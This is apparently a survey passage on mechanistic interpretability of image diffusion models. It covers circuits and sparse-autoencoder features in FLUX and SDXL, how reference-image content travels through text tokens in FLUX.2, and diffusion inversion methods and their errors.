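Some failures seem to arise between the text and image streams. For the prompt "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness is active on the word "without", so the text stream appears to represent the negation. But FLUX.1 schnell left the cat out of only 8.75% of pictures for prompts like this. Amplifying the emptiness features raised this to only 12.5%, while suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 pictures. It seems that "without" doesn't lead the model to suppress the cat features the way "dog" may.

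When prompted with "a bicycle with square wheels", FLUX draws round wheels, even though the text feature for roundness is much weaker than it is for a bicycle with round wheels. Suppressing that feature further had no effect. Amplifying image features for angular shapes added square outlines around the wheels, but the wheels stayed round. Mazur and colleagues propose that in such cases the correct information in the text stream never reaches the image stream, or reaches it too weakly to override the model's tendency to draw round wheels.

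Counting fails for a different reason. An image feature in block 14 was about five times as active for five apples as for one, but roughly equally active for three and five, so it can't represent an exact number. In the text stream, "five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight, so these features don't identify five specifically. Prompts for five objects produced 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" changed the average to 4.33, for "four" to 5.49, for "five" to 6.44 and for "seven" to 8.05. Amplifying the features for a larger number always produced more objects, but amplifying those for "five" made the count less accurate.

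### Circuits for left and right

For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of an image feature for red contains text features for "left". If the prompt swaps the two objects, the graph contains features for "right" instead. Suppressing the "left" features and amplifying the "right" features by a factor of 10 moved the red object to the right half in 85% of 80 pictures. A factor of 3 did almost nothing, and a factor of 30 ruined most of the pictures. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable features for position in the image stream.

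Smaller models can be explained more completely. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight spatial relations. Some models used T5 as the text encoder, while others used a random vector for each token plus a code for its position in the prompt, so the transformer itself had to extract the relation from the prompt.

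With random vectors, the model used one cross-attention head for placement and another for shape, much as in the small model that Li and Wang studied. The first, in layer 2, responds to the relation word and marks where the first object belongs in the image. It is active from the first step, before there is any picture. The second, in layer 4, becomes active later and connects each marked region with the word for its shape. Cutting the first head off from the relation words lowered placement accuracy from 67% to 33%, and cutting the second off from the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect.

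With T5, the transformer used a different circuit. T5 had already combined the relation and the objects, so the image tokens could get both from a single text token. The model learned faster, but its accuracy collapsed when Wang and colleagues added one filler word to the prompt. They suggest that the text encoder, rather than the diffusion transformer, may limit spatial accuracy in larger models.

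FLUX.1 also uses T5, and its "left" features are active across the whole phrase "red house on the left", which suggests that its text stream combines an object with its position too. It is unknown whether FLUX.1 is as sensitive to filler words, and it differs in having joint attention and far more varied training data.

### How far the results have been checked

Circuit studies of diffusion models are recent. In June 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* still described circuit analysis of image generators as a problem nobody had addressed systematically. No independent replication of the FLUX graphs seems to have been published yet.

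In the first version of the FLUX paper, from June 2026, Mazur and colleagues called their interventions "substantially more precise and effective than standard SAE-based steering". The current version drops this broader claim and reports the comparison with co-activation instead. All of its selection rules use the same transcoder features, so it still doesn't compare the graphs with steering by features from a separately trained SAE. Others could make that comparison using the 34 transcoders and six SAEs that Mazur and colleagues have released for FLUX.1 schnell.

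## Separating visual features from the words of the prompt

FLUX.1's feature for red regions looks purely visual, since it is active on red parts of any object. Yet it takes input from text features, including those for the words "stop sign". Whether to call it visual depends on the definition. Three definitions are worth keeping apart, because each needs its own test:

- The feature responds to what is in the image, whatever the prompt says. To test this, a researcher can run the model on one noisy photograph with several prompts, and on several photographs with one prompt. The feature's activation should follow the photograph and ignore the prompt.
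- No short phrase specifies the property. Here the researcher writes the best short description of a feature, generates pictures from it and checks whether the feature becomes active. If it mostly stays inactive, but adding it by hand produces the property, the phrase has missed something.
- The information reaches the output without passing through the text tokens. This calls for blocking the route through the text tokens and checking whether the property still arrives.

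A property can count as a visual feature under one definition but not another. In FLUX.2, for example, information about the colour of a reference picture passes through the text tokens even when the word for that colour isn't in the prompt.

### Turning on one feature with an empty prompt

If the prompt is empty, its words can't be the reason that an object appears. Surkov and colleagues used this in SDXL Turbo to see what a feature does by itself. They replaced one block's entire update with a multiple of the feature's decoder direction, the same at every patch:

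$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\,k\,\mu\,f$$

Here $D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$ is the residual stream entering the block at row $i$ and column $j$, $f$ is the decoder direction, and $\mu$ is the feature's average activation when active, measured on 50,000 examples. The factor $k$, which is 10 for these SAEs, is meant to make up for the other features, which the intervention switches off. The strength $\gamma$ is normally 1.

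The factor $k$ arguably overcompensates. Suppose ten features are usually active at 3 each and their directions are at right angles. Their sum has length $3\sqrt{10}$, or about 9.5, but the intervention adds a vector of length 30. Later layers therefore receive a stronger and more uniform signal than in ordinary generation.

Features of down.2.1 often produced objects related to what activates them in other pictures. Features of up.0.1, which normally act locally, produced texture-like images when active everywhere. Features of up.0.0 produced abstract images with no visible connection to the pictures that activate them most. The high texture score for up.0.0 came from such images, so it is probably weak evidence of what the block's features normally do.

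The resulting pictures depend on more than the one feature. The intervention replaces the update of one transformer block, while the other ten blocks and the convolutional layers run as usual. They still receive the starting noise, and the text encoder turns even an empty prompt into token vectors. With the seed that Surkov and colleagues used, the empty prompt without the intervention gives something like a nature painting with a lot of green and brown. A tuxedo feature in down.2.1 therefore acts on a picture that already has some content, and later blocks still supply the cloth and the shading.

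A successful result shows that the feature can have its effect without help from the prompt, but not that it is independent of the prompt in normal use. For example, cross-attention might write a direction into the image activations whenever the prompt contains "fox". Adding that direction by hand would probably produce a fox even with an empty prompt, even if only the word had ever activated it.

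### Position, borders, light and shadow

Some of the features that are hardest to request in a prompt concern location. In the sloth picture, besides the feature for the left edge of the main object, mid.0 had one for the left part of animal faces (4235) and one that was mostly active along the border of the image (473). These features are easy to describe, but it may be impossible to control them by describing them in a prompt. Adding "the left edge of the main object" would hardly help, since every object has a left edge.

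Activations throughout the network also contain information about a patch's position. Surkov and colleagues predicted each patch's row and column using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of the activations. The probes were 95.6% to 99.4% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing one coordinate on a 16 by 16 grid.

The convolutional layers probably provide this information, because they fill in zeros beyond the edge of the grid. Patches at the border therefore get different values from those in the middle, and later layers can pass the difference inwards.

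The probes show that the residual stream entering each block contains position, but not that the model uses it to compose a picture. The SAE features come from the block's update instead, so the border feature in mid.0 is better evidence that this block adds something that depends on location, though changing the block's features had only subtle effects on the image. A more direct test of whether the model uses position would remove the directions the probes rely on and check whether objects end up in odd places.

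Features for light and shadow are a less clear case. Turning up feature 500 of up.0.1 adds shadow and turning it down adds light, while feature 2727 does the reverse. Whether light and shadow count as unnameable depends on how precisely someone wants to specify them. A user can prompt for "dramatic lighting", but can't easily use words to set the amount of shadow on one patch of a sleeve.

Automatic labels are a poor guide here. GPT-4o failed to name the features of mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1, which could mean that the features are hard to name or that GPT-4o is bad at naming them. The vision-only labelling that Tinaz and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produces a list of object names, so it has no label for a feature such as a border.

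### Features of images that never had a prompt

Another approach is to look for features in a representation computed from images alone. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained an SAE on CLIP image embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers and describes a whole image. The SAE had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 were ever active.

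Daujotas tested what a feature does by changing its value in an embedding and giving the result to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates pictures from CLIP image embeddings. The SAE explained 88% of the variance, but the unexplained part included some of what made the pictures attractive, so Daujotas added it back after each change. Daujotas doesn't report how many features are active per image, which makes the 88% hard to compare with other SAEs.

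Many of the most active features related to image borders, compression artefacts and tiny differences in light or shadow. Features for dogs, objects, backgrounds and styles were less active. There were also features for groups of two or three things. The prominence of borders and artefacts fits the idea that a dictionary learned from images contains much that nobody would write in a prompt, although a very active feature can have little effect on the picture.

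Daujotas also made an "icon" for each feature by adding it to a standard template picture at 7.5 times its maximum activation. A human reviewer judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 icons clearly showed the feature's effect. Gemini then named features from their top images and icons, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 names as good or great. Some features may have a visible effect but no good short name. The gap could also arise because Gemini named some features poorly, and the two ratings measure different things. The features that barely changed the template tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts, so the icons did not clearly show some of the features that prompts are least likely to mention.

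No prompt influenced these embeddings, but language shaped the encoder, because CLIP was trained to match images with captions. CLIP also doesn't cleanly separate what an image shows from the text written in it. In a typographic attack, a word written on an object makes CLIP misclassify the object as the thing the word names. *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected SAE features in the image encoder defends against these attacks, and that steering worked best in the middle layers.

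A feature of CLIP's embedding also may not exist in SDXL or FLUX. Kandinsky can generate images that show the effect of changing the feature, but this only shows that the generator responds to the embedding. A single embedding for the whole image also doesn't show at which patch a feature is active.

### Variation between pictures of the same prompt

If a model draws many pictures of "a monster" from different noise, the prompt can't explain how they differ. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, used this to find properties that the prompt leaves open. Their method has four steps:

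1. The diffusion model generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, and the researchers keep the estimate of the final image at each denoising step.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns each estimate into an embedding.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most.
4. For each direction $v_i$, the researchers train a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the weights of the cross-attention layers. It works as a slider, because they can scale its effect up or down.

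Training reduces

$$L_i = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_0^{(i)}) - \phi(\hat{x}_0),\ v_i\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the CLIP encoder, $\hat{x}_0$ is the estimated image without the adapter and $\hat{x}_0^{(i)}$ is the estimate with it. The loss is zero when the adapter moves the embedding exactly along $v_i$. Most experiments used SDXL-DMD, a four-step distilled version of SDXL, and Gandikota and colleagues also show sliders for SDXL, SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell.

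Prompts differ greatly in how much visual variation they leave open. For "person", the 50th component was about as large as the 20th for "waterfalls". The sliders also covered a lot of variation without using style names. Gandikota and colleagues split the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions and compared the results with pictures prompted by 4,388 style names that users had collected by hand. Viewers found the slider pictures more diverse in 54% of comparisons, which is close to a tie.

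In a separate study of ordinary concepts, viewers found pictures made with sliders more diverse than those from plain SDXL-DMD in 72.4% of comparisons. The figure fell to 62.5% when a language model had expanded the prompts, so more detailed wording apparently recovers only some of the variation. But the sliders can also push pictures further apart than ordinary noise does, so their remaining advantage doesn't measure what words can't express.

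Many of the properties have names. Gandikota and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the sliders for "monster" and "car" from pairs of pictures. Holding the prompt fixed finds properties that the prompt leaves open, which a longer prompt might specify.

The directions also depend on the encoder. DINO-v2, which learned from images without captions, gave about as much diversity as CLIP, while the face-recognition model FaceNet gave finer facial directions. FaceNet's sliders for "person" also worked on "police", "athlete" and "dog". The sliders are useful, but they don't identify features that SDXL already uses, because the directions come from the encoder and training the adapters changes SDXL to produce them. The changes are in cross-attention, so a slider for a visual property may work by altering how the prompt affects the image.

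### What passes through the text tokens in FLUX.2

FLUX.2 can take a reference image as well as a prompt. It puts the reference tokens, the text tokens and the tokens of the new picture in one sequence, where all three groups can attend to one another. A property of the reference can therefore reach the new picture directly or through the text tokens.

In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues traced these routes in the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein. They put together 2,875 editing tasks:

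| Task | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Object addition | 789 | add an object to a photographed scene |
| Object removal | 726 | remove an object from a scene |
| Human customisation | 140 | show the same person in a new setting |
| Colour transfer | 320 | draw an object in the colour of a plain reference |
| Style transfer | 900 | show a drawn or real subject doing something new |

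The instructions never named the property under study. For example, one was for a chair "in this color", so the model had to get the green from the reference.

Ge and colleagues used three interventions. The first, T2I Lens, shows what the text tokens contain. It saves their activations partway through an edit and uses them as the text input for a new generation with an empty prompt and no reference. Anything in the new picture that resembles the reference must have come through those activations. They usually saved the activations after the eighth double-stream block, where reference content had become visible. For colour, they used the tenth single-stream block and a single denoising step, which showed the colour more clearly.

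Attention knockout tests which route the model depends on by stopping either the text tokens or the new picture's tokens from attending to the reference at every layer. Patching copies text-token activations from one edit into another that has the same instruction but a different reference and noise. If the second picture takes on the colour of the first reference, the text tokens must have carried that colour.

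| Intervention | Outcome counted | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I Lens | property appears | 100.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| Text can't read the reference | property lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| New picture can't read the reference | property lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Text activations copied | property transfers | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |

The three interventions give consistent results for colour and style. The text tokens contain the property, blocking their access to the reference usually removes it, and copying their activations transfers it. T2I Lens also recovered some aspect of the scene in 76.8% of the object additions and 69.0% of the removals, though for these tasks any visible trace of the reference counted as a success.

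Ge and colleagues also blocked information from passing directly from the reference to the new picture in the early blocks, then cut the reference off from everything in the later ones. The style still appeared when the cut came after the eighth double-stream block, but colour needed a later cut, after the tenth single-stream block. Since the reference could never pass information directly to the picture, only the text tokens could have carried it. This is strong evidence that style and colour travel through the text tokens, although they show only selected examples and give no success rates.

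### Does a person's identity bypass the text tokens completely?

A person's identity mostly travels directly from the reference to the new picture. Still, when Ge and colleagues blocked the route through the text tokens, the block destroyed the person's identity in 45.6% of pictures. This result doesn't support their wording that the block "barely changes" identity, which they conclude skips the text tokens entirely. The text tokens may carry part of the information needed to preserve a face, or the block may disturb the model more generally. Blocking the same amount of unrelated attention would help separate these explanations.

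The patching result doesn't settle the question either. When Ge and colleagues copy the text activations, the model can still use the new picture's own reference directly, so information about the second person could mask any trace of the first in the copied activations. Repeating the experiment with that direct route blocked would better test whether the text tokens contain anything about identity. T2I Lens removes the competing information, and it recovered general traits such as race but never the individual. However, it can only reveal information that FLUX.2 can use as text input.

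All these percentages come from a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Ge and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements. When the text tokens couldn't read the reference, the model was asked whether the property was lost. When the new picture couldn't read it, the model was asked whether the property was preserved. It had to answer no if it couldn't tell, so unclear cases counted as preserved in the first condition and as lost in the second. This exaggerates the contrast for identity and understates it for colour and style. The confidence intervals for identity imply only about 90 pictures per condition. They don't overlap, so the direct route probably matters more, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

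In FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier model that also takes a reference image, the direct route can carry enough visual information for the model to copy the reference instead of editing it. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, forced the new picture's tokens to put all their attention on the reference in the early double-stream blocks. The more blocks they did this in, the more the model reproduced the reference. When the reference was black, the output turned black.

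When they removed this attention instead, the model still produced plausible edits. One reason they give, citing the FLUX.2 result, is that reference content can travel through the text tokens. But plausible edits also appeared with the black reference, which has no content to pass on, so the model may often be generating only what the instruction describes. Their intervention also covered only double-stream blocks, so later blocks could still attend to the reference.

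### Colour without a word for it

The reference content in FLUX.2 isn't stored on the words of the instruction. Ge and colleagues repeated the experiments separately on the padding tokens and on the content tokens, which encode the instruction itself:

| Intervention | Text positions | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text can't read the reference: property lost | padding | 70.0% | 62.9% | 16.7% |
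| | content | 5.0% | 27.6% | 7.8% |
| Text activations copied: property transfers | padding | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| | content | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Copying only the padding works almost as well as copying everything, so padding tokens can hold reference content as well as information about the picture being generated. Blocking only the padding is less effective than blocking all the text tokens, perhaps because the content tokens then partly compensate. Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ordinary generation with the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2, where 92% of the image's attention to the text goes to fixed formatting tokens rather than the words of the prompt.

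So information can pass through the text tokens without being put into words. Ge and colleagues nevertheless propose that the text tokens carry only what language can describe, because the tokens' activations still work as text input after absorbing the reference. Their tasks can't really test this. The colour references were eight solid colours, and the judge checked only for the predominant colour. The results therefore don't show whether the text tokens pass on an exact shade or something closer to "green". Testing pairs of greens that no common word distinguishes would show which. A limit on how much information the text tokens can carry could also explain the results, since conveying a face takes more detail than conveying a plain colour. In that case, adding padding tokens might let some of a person's identity through.

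### Why there is still no clean list of visual features

These methods avoid the prompt in different ways, but none produces a list of features inside SDXL or FLUX that respond only to the image. The main obstacle is that researchers train their SAEs on image activations that the prompt has already shaped. In SDXL Turbo, the prompt shapes them before down.2.1 runs, and in FLUX.1 it can start to do so in the first block.

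Sparsity can make visual features harder to separate from the words of the prompt. Suppose a block adds a direction $v$ where fox fur has formed and another direction $w$ where cross-attention has brought in the word "fox". In pictures generated from captions, $v$ and $w$ will usually occur together. An SAE can then represent $v + w as one feature, which frees one of its $k$ active features to represent something else. People would reasonably name this feature "fox fur", although part of it comes from the word.

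The activations for a given photograph can still change with the prompt. *Revelio* showed this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a test with breed names in the prompt. Inverting a photograph under an empty prompt removes the influence of the words, but features learned from prompted images may still combine the influences of image and prompt.

Running several photographs with several prompts, including prompts that don't match, would at least measure the mixture. Take a fur feature with these invented activations:

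| Photograph | Prompt "a fox" | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| fox | 6 | 4 |
| stone wall | 2 | 0 |

The average activation is 3. Changing the photograph moves the activation 2 above or below this average, and changing the prompt moves it 1 above or below. The photograph therefore accounts for 4/5 of the variance and the prompt for 1/5. Real features would also show interactions. For instance, the word "fox" might matter only where the photograph already contains fur. By this measure, most features would probably fall between purely visual and purely verbal, so any list of visual features would need a cut-off.

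## Combining diffusion inversion with sparse autoencoder features

SDXL and FLUX generate images from random noise, so their usual denoising process does not take an existing photograph as input. To study photographs, *Revelio* and ConceptAttention added random noise to them and ran the network on the result. Diffusion inversion instead runs the sampler backwards, from the photograph to a noise latent from which the same sampler should regenerate it. This gives the photograph a latent at every denoising step, so a researcher can read the features at each step, change some of them and see how the regenerated picture differs.

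Inversion also works with an empty prompt, in which case no description of the photograph could have activated the features. This makes the features "purely visual" in only one sense of the term.

### Running the sampler backwards

A DDIM step takes the latent from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$. Combining its two equations gives

$$z_s = \frac{a_s}{a_t}\,z_t + \left(b_s - \frac{a_s b_t}{a_t}\right)\hat\epsilon(z_t, t)$$

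Inversion starts with $z_s$ and needs $z_t$, so it solves for the noisier latent:

$$z_t = \frac{a_t}{a_s}\,z_s + \left(b_t - \frac{a_t b_s}{a_s}\right)\hat\epsilon(z_t, t)$$

This equation is exact, but the unknown $z_t$ also appears on the right-hand side as an input to the network. DDIM inversion therefore replaces $\hat\epsilon(z_t, t)$ with $\hat\epsilon(z_s, t)$, which it can compute. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) uses this version. *Don't Forget your Inverse DDIM for Image Editing* (Gomez-Trenado, Mesejo and colleagues, 2025) also gives the network the lower noise level, $\hat\epsilon(z_s, s)$. Both versions assume that the noise estimate hardly changes over one step.

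Rectified flow has the same problem. The sampling step $z_s = z_t - (t-s)\,\hat v(z_t, t)$ becomes

$$z_t = z_s + (t-s)\,\hat v(z_t, t) \approx z_s + (t-s)\,\hat v(z_s, s)$$

The approximation treats the velocity at the start and end of the step as equal. This would cause no error if every path from noise to image were straight, with constant velocity. FLUX.1 learns from straight lines, but its network predicts the average velocity of the lines that pass through a point, so the paths it follows can bend.

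### Why few-step models invert badly

In a simple example, the latent is a single number $z$ and the model's velocity is $v(z) = z$. An inversion step of 0.1 from an image value of 1 gives 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. The sampling step back uses the velocity at 1.1, so it returns 1.1 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.99. With a step of 0.5, inversion gives 1.5 and sampling returns 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Making the step five times as long increases the error 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25.

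A model with few steps needs long ones to get from image to noise. In the toy model, going all the way out and back in $N$ equal steps multiplies the starting value by $(1 - 1/N^2)^N$:

| Steps each way | Value returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

In the one-step case, the sampler maps every latent to zero, so no method could recover the noise. SDXL Turbo's one-step pictures do depend on the noise, but nothing guarantees that each picture corresponds to exactly one noise latent.

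Gong, Zhu and Zhang (2025) write in *InstantEdit* that DDIM inversion needs more than about 20 steps. They compared reconstructions from SDXL Turbo using DDIM inversion to reconstructions from PeRFlow, a few-step model trained to have straight paths within each of several time windows. The PeRFlow reconstructions were visibly better. This fits the explanation that straighter paths make inversion more accurate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of straightness, because their PeRFlow model is based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and differs from SDXL Turbo in other ways too.

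### A good reconstruction can come from the wrong noise

Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani measured inversion errors in three small diffusion models that work on pixels and take no prompt. They generated pictures from known noise in 50 steps, inverted them and compared the recovered noise with the original. They also regenerated each picture from the recovered noise, and from a point halfway between the true noise and the recovered noise. If the true and recovered noise are close, the halfway point should give the same picture. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

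| Method | Faces: noise | Faces: picture | Faces: halfway picture | Bedrooms: noise | Bedrooms: picture | Bedrooms: halfway picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.795 | 0.029 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Fixed-point iteration | 0.879 | 0.00002 | 1.304 | 0.151 | 0.00012 | 0.118 |
| Hybrid | 0.239 | 0.00002 | 0.139 | 0.092 | 0.00010 | 0.061 |

Fixed-point iteration refines the unknown latent by putting each estimate back into the exact equation:

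$$z_t^{(n+1)} = \frac{a_t}{a_s}\,z_s + \left(b_t - \frac{a_t b_s}{a_s}\right)\hat\epsilon\big(z_t^{(n)}, t\big)$$

In the toy model with a step of 0.5, the estimates 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on converge to 2. A sampling step from 2 returns exactly 1. The exact solution of the differential equation is about 1.65, not 2, so fixed-point iteration inverts the sampler, including its error.

On faces, fixed-point iteration reduced the picture error by a factor of about 1,500 but left the noise slightly further from the truth than DDIM inversion did. A noise error of 0.879 is considerable, since two unrelated noise maps would have an error of 2. The recovered noise also showed the outline of the person's head. Zeng and colleagues say that fixed-point methods generally estimate the noise poorly, but their results support this only for faces. For bedrooms, and for a third model that draws churches,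 fixed-point iteration recovered the noise better than DDIM inversion.

Most of the trouble seems to start at the first inversion step, where the input is a clean picture. The approximation was inaccurate there even with 1,000 steps, probably because a clean picture contains no noise for the network to estimate. For this first step, the hybrid method in the table uses 1,000 gradient descent updates to find a latent that the sampler turns into the picture. It switches to fixed-point iteration for the remaining steps, where gradient descent worked poorly. Zeng and colleagues don't know why. The hybrid takes 76 seconds per picture, compared with 15 for fixed-point iteration and 1.5 for DDIM inversion.

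These numbers don't transfer directly to SDXL or FLUX, which add an autoencoder and a prompt. A photograph also has no known true noise, and there may be no noise latent that regenerates it exactly. In those models too, a nearly perfect reconstruction probably doesn't guarantee that the recovered noise resembles the noise the model normally starts from.

### Repairs that correct the path

The early fixes mainly dealt with guidance. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner, 2026) explains that classifier-free guidance amplifies reconstruction errors, so the path from the inverted noise drifts away from the photograph. Null-text inversion (Mokady et al., 2022) first inverts the photograph with a guidance scale of 1 and stores the latent at every step. It then samples with a scale of 7.5, adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt at each step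 until the sampler's latent is close to the stored one. Gomez-Trenado and colleagues say such optimisation takes more than a minute for a 512-pixel picture.

*DIA* (2025) describes two alternatives that require less computation. Negative-prompt inversion replaces the empty prompt with the photograph's own, so the two passes give the same output during reconstruction and there is no difference to amplify. PnP inversion stores the offset between the inversion and reconstruction paths and adds it back during sampling.

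Much of this is unnecessary for reading features under an empty prompt, because the passes with and without the prompt are then identical and the guidance formula returns the same prediction at any scale. The ordinary inversion error remains.

For FLUX, newer methods use better numerical solvers. *Inject Where It Matters* (2026) describes the second-order RF-Solver, which takes half a step, evaluates the velocity at this midpoint and uses it for the full step. In the toy model with a step of 0.5, inversion gives 1.625 and the return step gives 1.016, compared with 0.75 using ordinary steps. Each midpoint step calls the network twice, but two ordinary steps of 0.25 use the same number of calls and return only 0.88.

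*Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) tested fixed-point methods on FLUX.1 dev with 15 inversion steps of 10 iterations each. Regenerating the picture took another 15 steps, for a total of 165 network calls. The editing comparison used only 4 iterations per step, which brought the total down to 75 calls, about the same as RF-Solver's 76. An accurate inversion of FLUX can therefore take several times as many calls as generating a new picture, which takes 28 at the settings Konovalova and colleagues used.

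### Repairs that bring back the original picture

Other methods accept an imperfect inversion and copy information from the photograph into the new run. According to *SlerpFlow* (2026), RF-Editing records attention values in FLUX while inverting the photograph and reuses them during generation. RF-Inversion uses the photograph to guide both inversion and generation.

*LAMS-Edit* (Fu and Okatani, 2026) mixes the latents and attention maps from DDIM inversion into the new run, with weights that decrease as generation proceeds. Fu and Okatani did this because Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits images by reusing attention weights, works poorly when it starts from inverted noise. They suggest that the noise latent alone doesn't capture all the essential information about the picture. But if the inversion were exact, the latent would determine the whole reconstruction under the same prompt, so missing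 detail in a reconstruction points to an inversion error. In an edit, the same noise can lead to a different picture even with exact inversion, because the prompt has changed.

Copying attention values from the original image makes edits look better but makes feature experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher suppresses a fur feature in an image-stream block of FLUX while later layers still receive attention values recorded from the original. If the fur remains, the feature may be unimportant, or the copied values may have restored the fur. Null-text inversion has a related problem, since its optimised embeddings depend on the photograph and reach every cross-attention layer. Fixed-point iteration and higher-order solvers suit feature experiments better because they leave the model's forward run unchanged.

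*SteerFlow* (2026) also describes FlowEdit, an alternative for rectified flow models that needs no inversion. FlowEdit pairs the photograph with newly sampled noise at every step. It can preserve the photograph's structure well, but the result can vary considerably with the random seed, which makes small effects of a feature harder to detect.

### Measuring edits with PIEBench

PIEBench tests how well such methods edit a given picture. It has 700 pictures of natural and artificial scenes, divided into people, animals, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes, and covers ten types of edit, such as changing an object or a style. Each picture comes with a prompt for the original, a prompt for the desired result and, where the task allows, a hand-drawn mask, which is used to measure changes to the background separately from whether the edit worked. RIEBench's prompts come from PIEBench, but Surkov and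 colleagues generated both pictures in each pair, so its results don't involve inversion.

Gong and colleagues compared their method, InstantEdit, with other four-step methods on PIEBench. InstantEdit inverts PeRFlow and uses the stored latents to correct the new run. ReNoise uses fixed-point iteration and corrects the noise to make it more Gaussian. TurboEdit, which was designed for SDXL Turbo, adds noise to the photograph instead of running the network backwards. InfEdit needs no inversion. PSNR measures how closely the background matches the original, and an increase of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error. The CLIP score measures how well the edited region matches the target prompt.

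| Method | Network calls | Background PSNR | Background LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNoise | 16 | 24.89 | 0.083 | 21.68 |
| TurboEdit | 4 | 24.59 | 0.078 | 22.30 |
| InfEdit | 4 | 26.75 | 0.051 | 22.27 |
| InstantEdit | 8 | 27.96 | 0.044 | 22.82 |

InstantEdit does best on all three measures, and its background scores are close to those of several 50-step methods in the same comparison. This is weak evidence that it recovers good noise, because it also gives the network an edge map of the original picture and returns to the stored latents at every step, which could preserve the background even if the inversion were poor. InfEdit, which doesn't invert the picture at all, also preserves the background better than ReNoise. Editing benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about which inversion method is best for reading features.

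### Learned style directions on photographs

Reimann and colleagues combined inversion with learned directions for style in Stable Diffusion. They applied image filters to photographs at different strengths, varying properties such as outline width, contrast or the splatter of watercolour paint. They then trained extra attention layers in a ControlNet, an additional network that here also receives the picture's edges. The direction for an attribute $A$ at strength $k$ is the difference between two predictions:

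$$g_A = \epsilon_A(\lambda_A = k) - \epsilon_A(\lambda_A = 0)$$

The method adds a multiple of $g_A$ to the original model's noise prediction at every denoising step except the first tenth, when small changes could still alter the layout.

To edit a photograph, they adapted null-text inversion by optimising the embedding that stands for zero strength of the attribute, rather than the embedding of the empty prompt. In one example, optimising both embeddings gave a better reconstruction, but changing the black point then failed to produce the intended edit. Optimising only the zero-strength embedding gave a worse reconstruction but a better edit. Although this is a single picture, it shows that a setup chosen for its reconstruction can make a direction appear ineffective.

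The directions were learned from examples of a filter and act on the network's output, so they are not SAE features. The edits show that a user can apply such a direction to a photograph, but not that Stable Diffusion already represented outline width as a separate property.

### The closest study with a sparse autoencoder

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining inversion with SAE features. Its diffusion models work on pixels and draw only faces, churches or dogs. They take no text, so prompts can't influence the features. The researchers inverted photographs with DDIM and trained an SAE with 65,536 features on activations from the U-Net's bottleneck, where each patch holds 512 numbers, using only the noisier half of the process.

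They then learned a linear map for each concept, such as smiling, from 1,000 photographs. The map takes the feature activations $z$ and predicts a shift in the U-Net's activations. Its training rewards shifts that move the picture from "face" towards "smiling face" according to CLIP while keeping it close to the original. For the edit, the researchers kept only the feature $i$ with the largest weights in the map:

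$$\Delta h = \alpha\,z_i\,w_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength and $w_i$ is the map's column for the feature. They tested each of five attributes on 32 photographs from CelebA-HQ. Their main measure, the editing precision ratio, is the average change in a classifier's score for the edited attribute divided by the average change for all other attributes. They also reported this ratio for photographs they inverted and regenerated without an edit.

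| Attribute | Ratio without an edit | Ratio with the feature | Best other method | LPIPS with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 4.47 | 3.36 | 0.243 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.191 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.305 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.16 | 2.06 | 0.233 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.221 |

In the control run, which had no edit, the pictures already had an LPIPS of 0.169 from the original photographs, so much of the visible change in the edited pictures may come from inversion rather than from the feature. Inversion changed facial identity much less than the edits did. On a scale where 1 means an identical face representation, faces regenerated without an edit scored 0.943 and edited ones scored between 0.387 and 0.761.

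The feature edits have the highest ratio for every attribute, but the lead is large only for smiling. The other differences are much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.6 to 2.3. The ratio also measures the size of a change but not its direction, so removing a smile would score as well as adding one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio varies considerably with the classifier.

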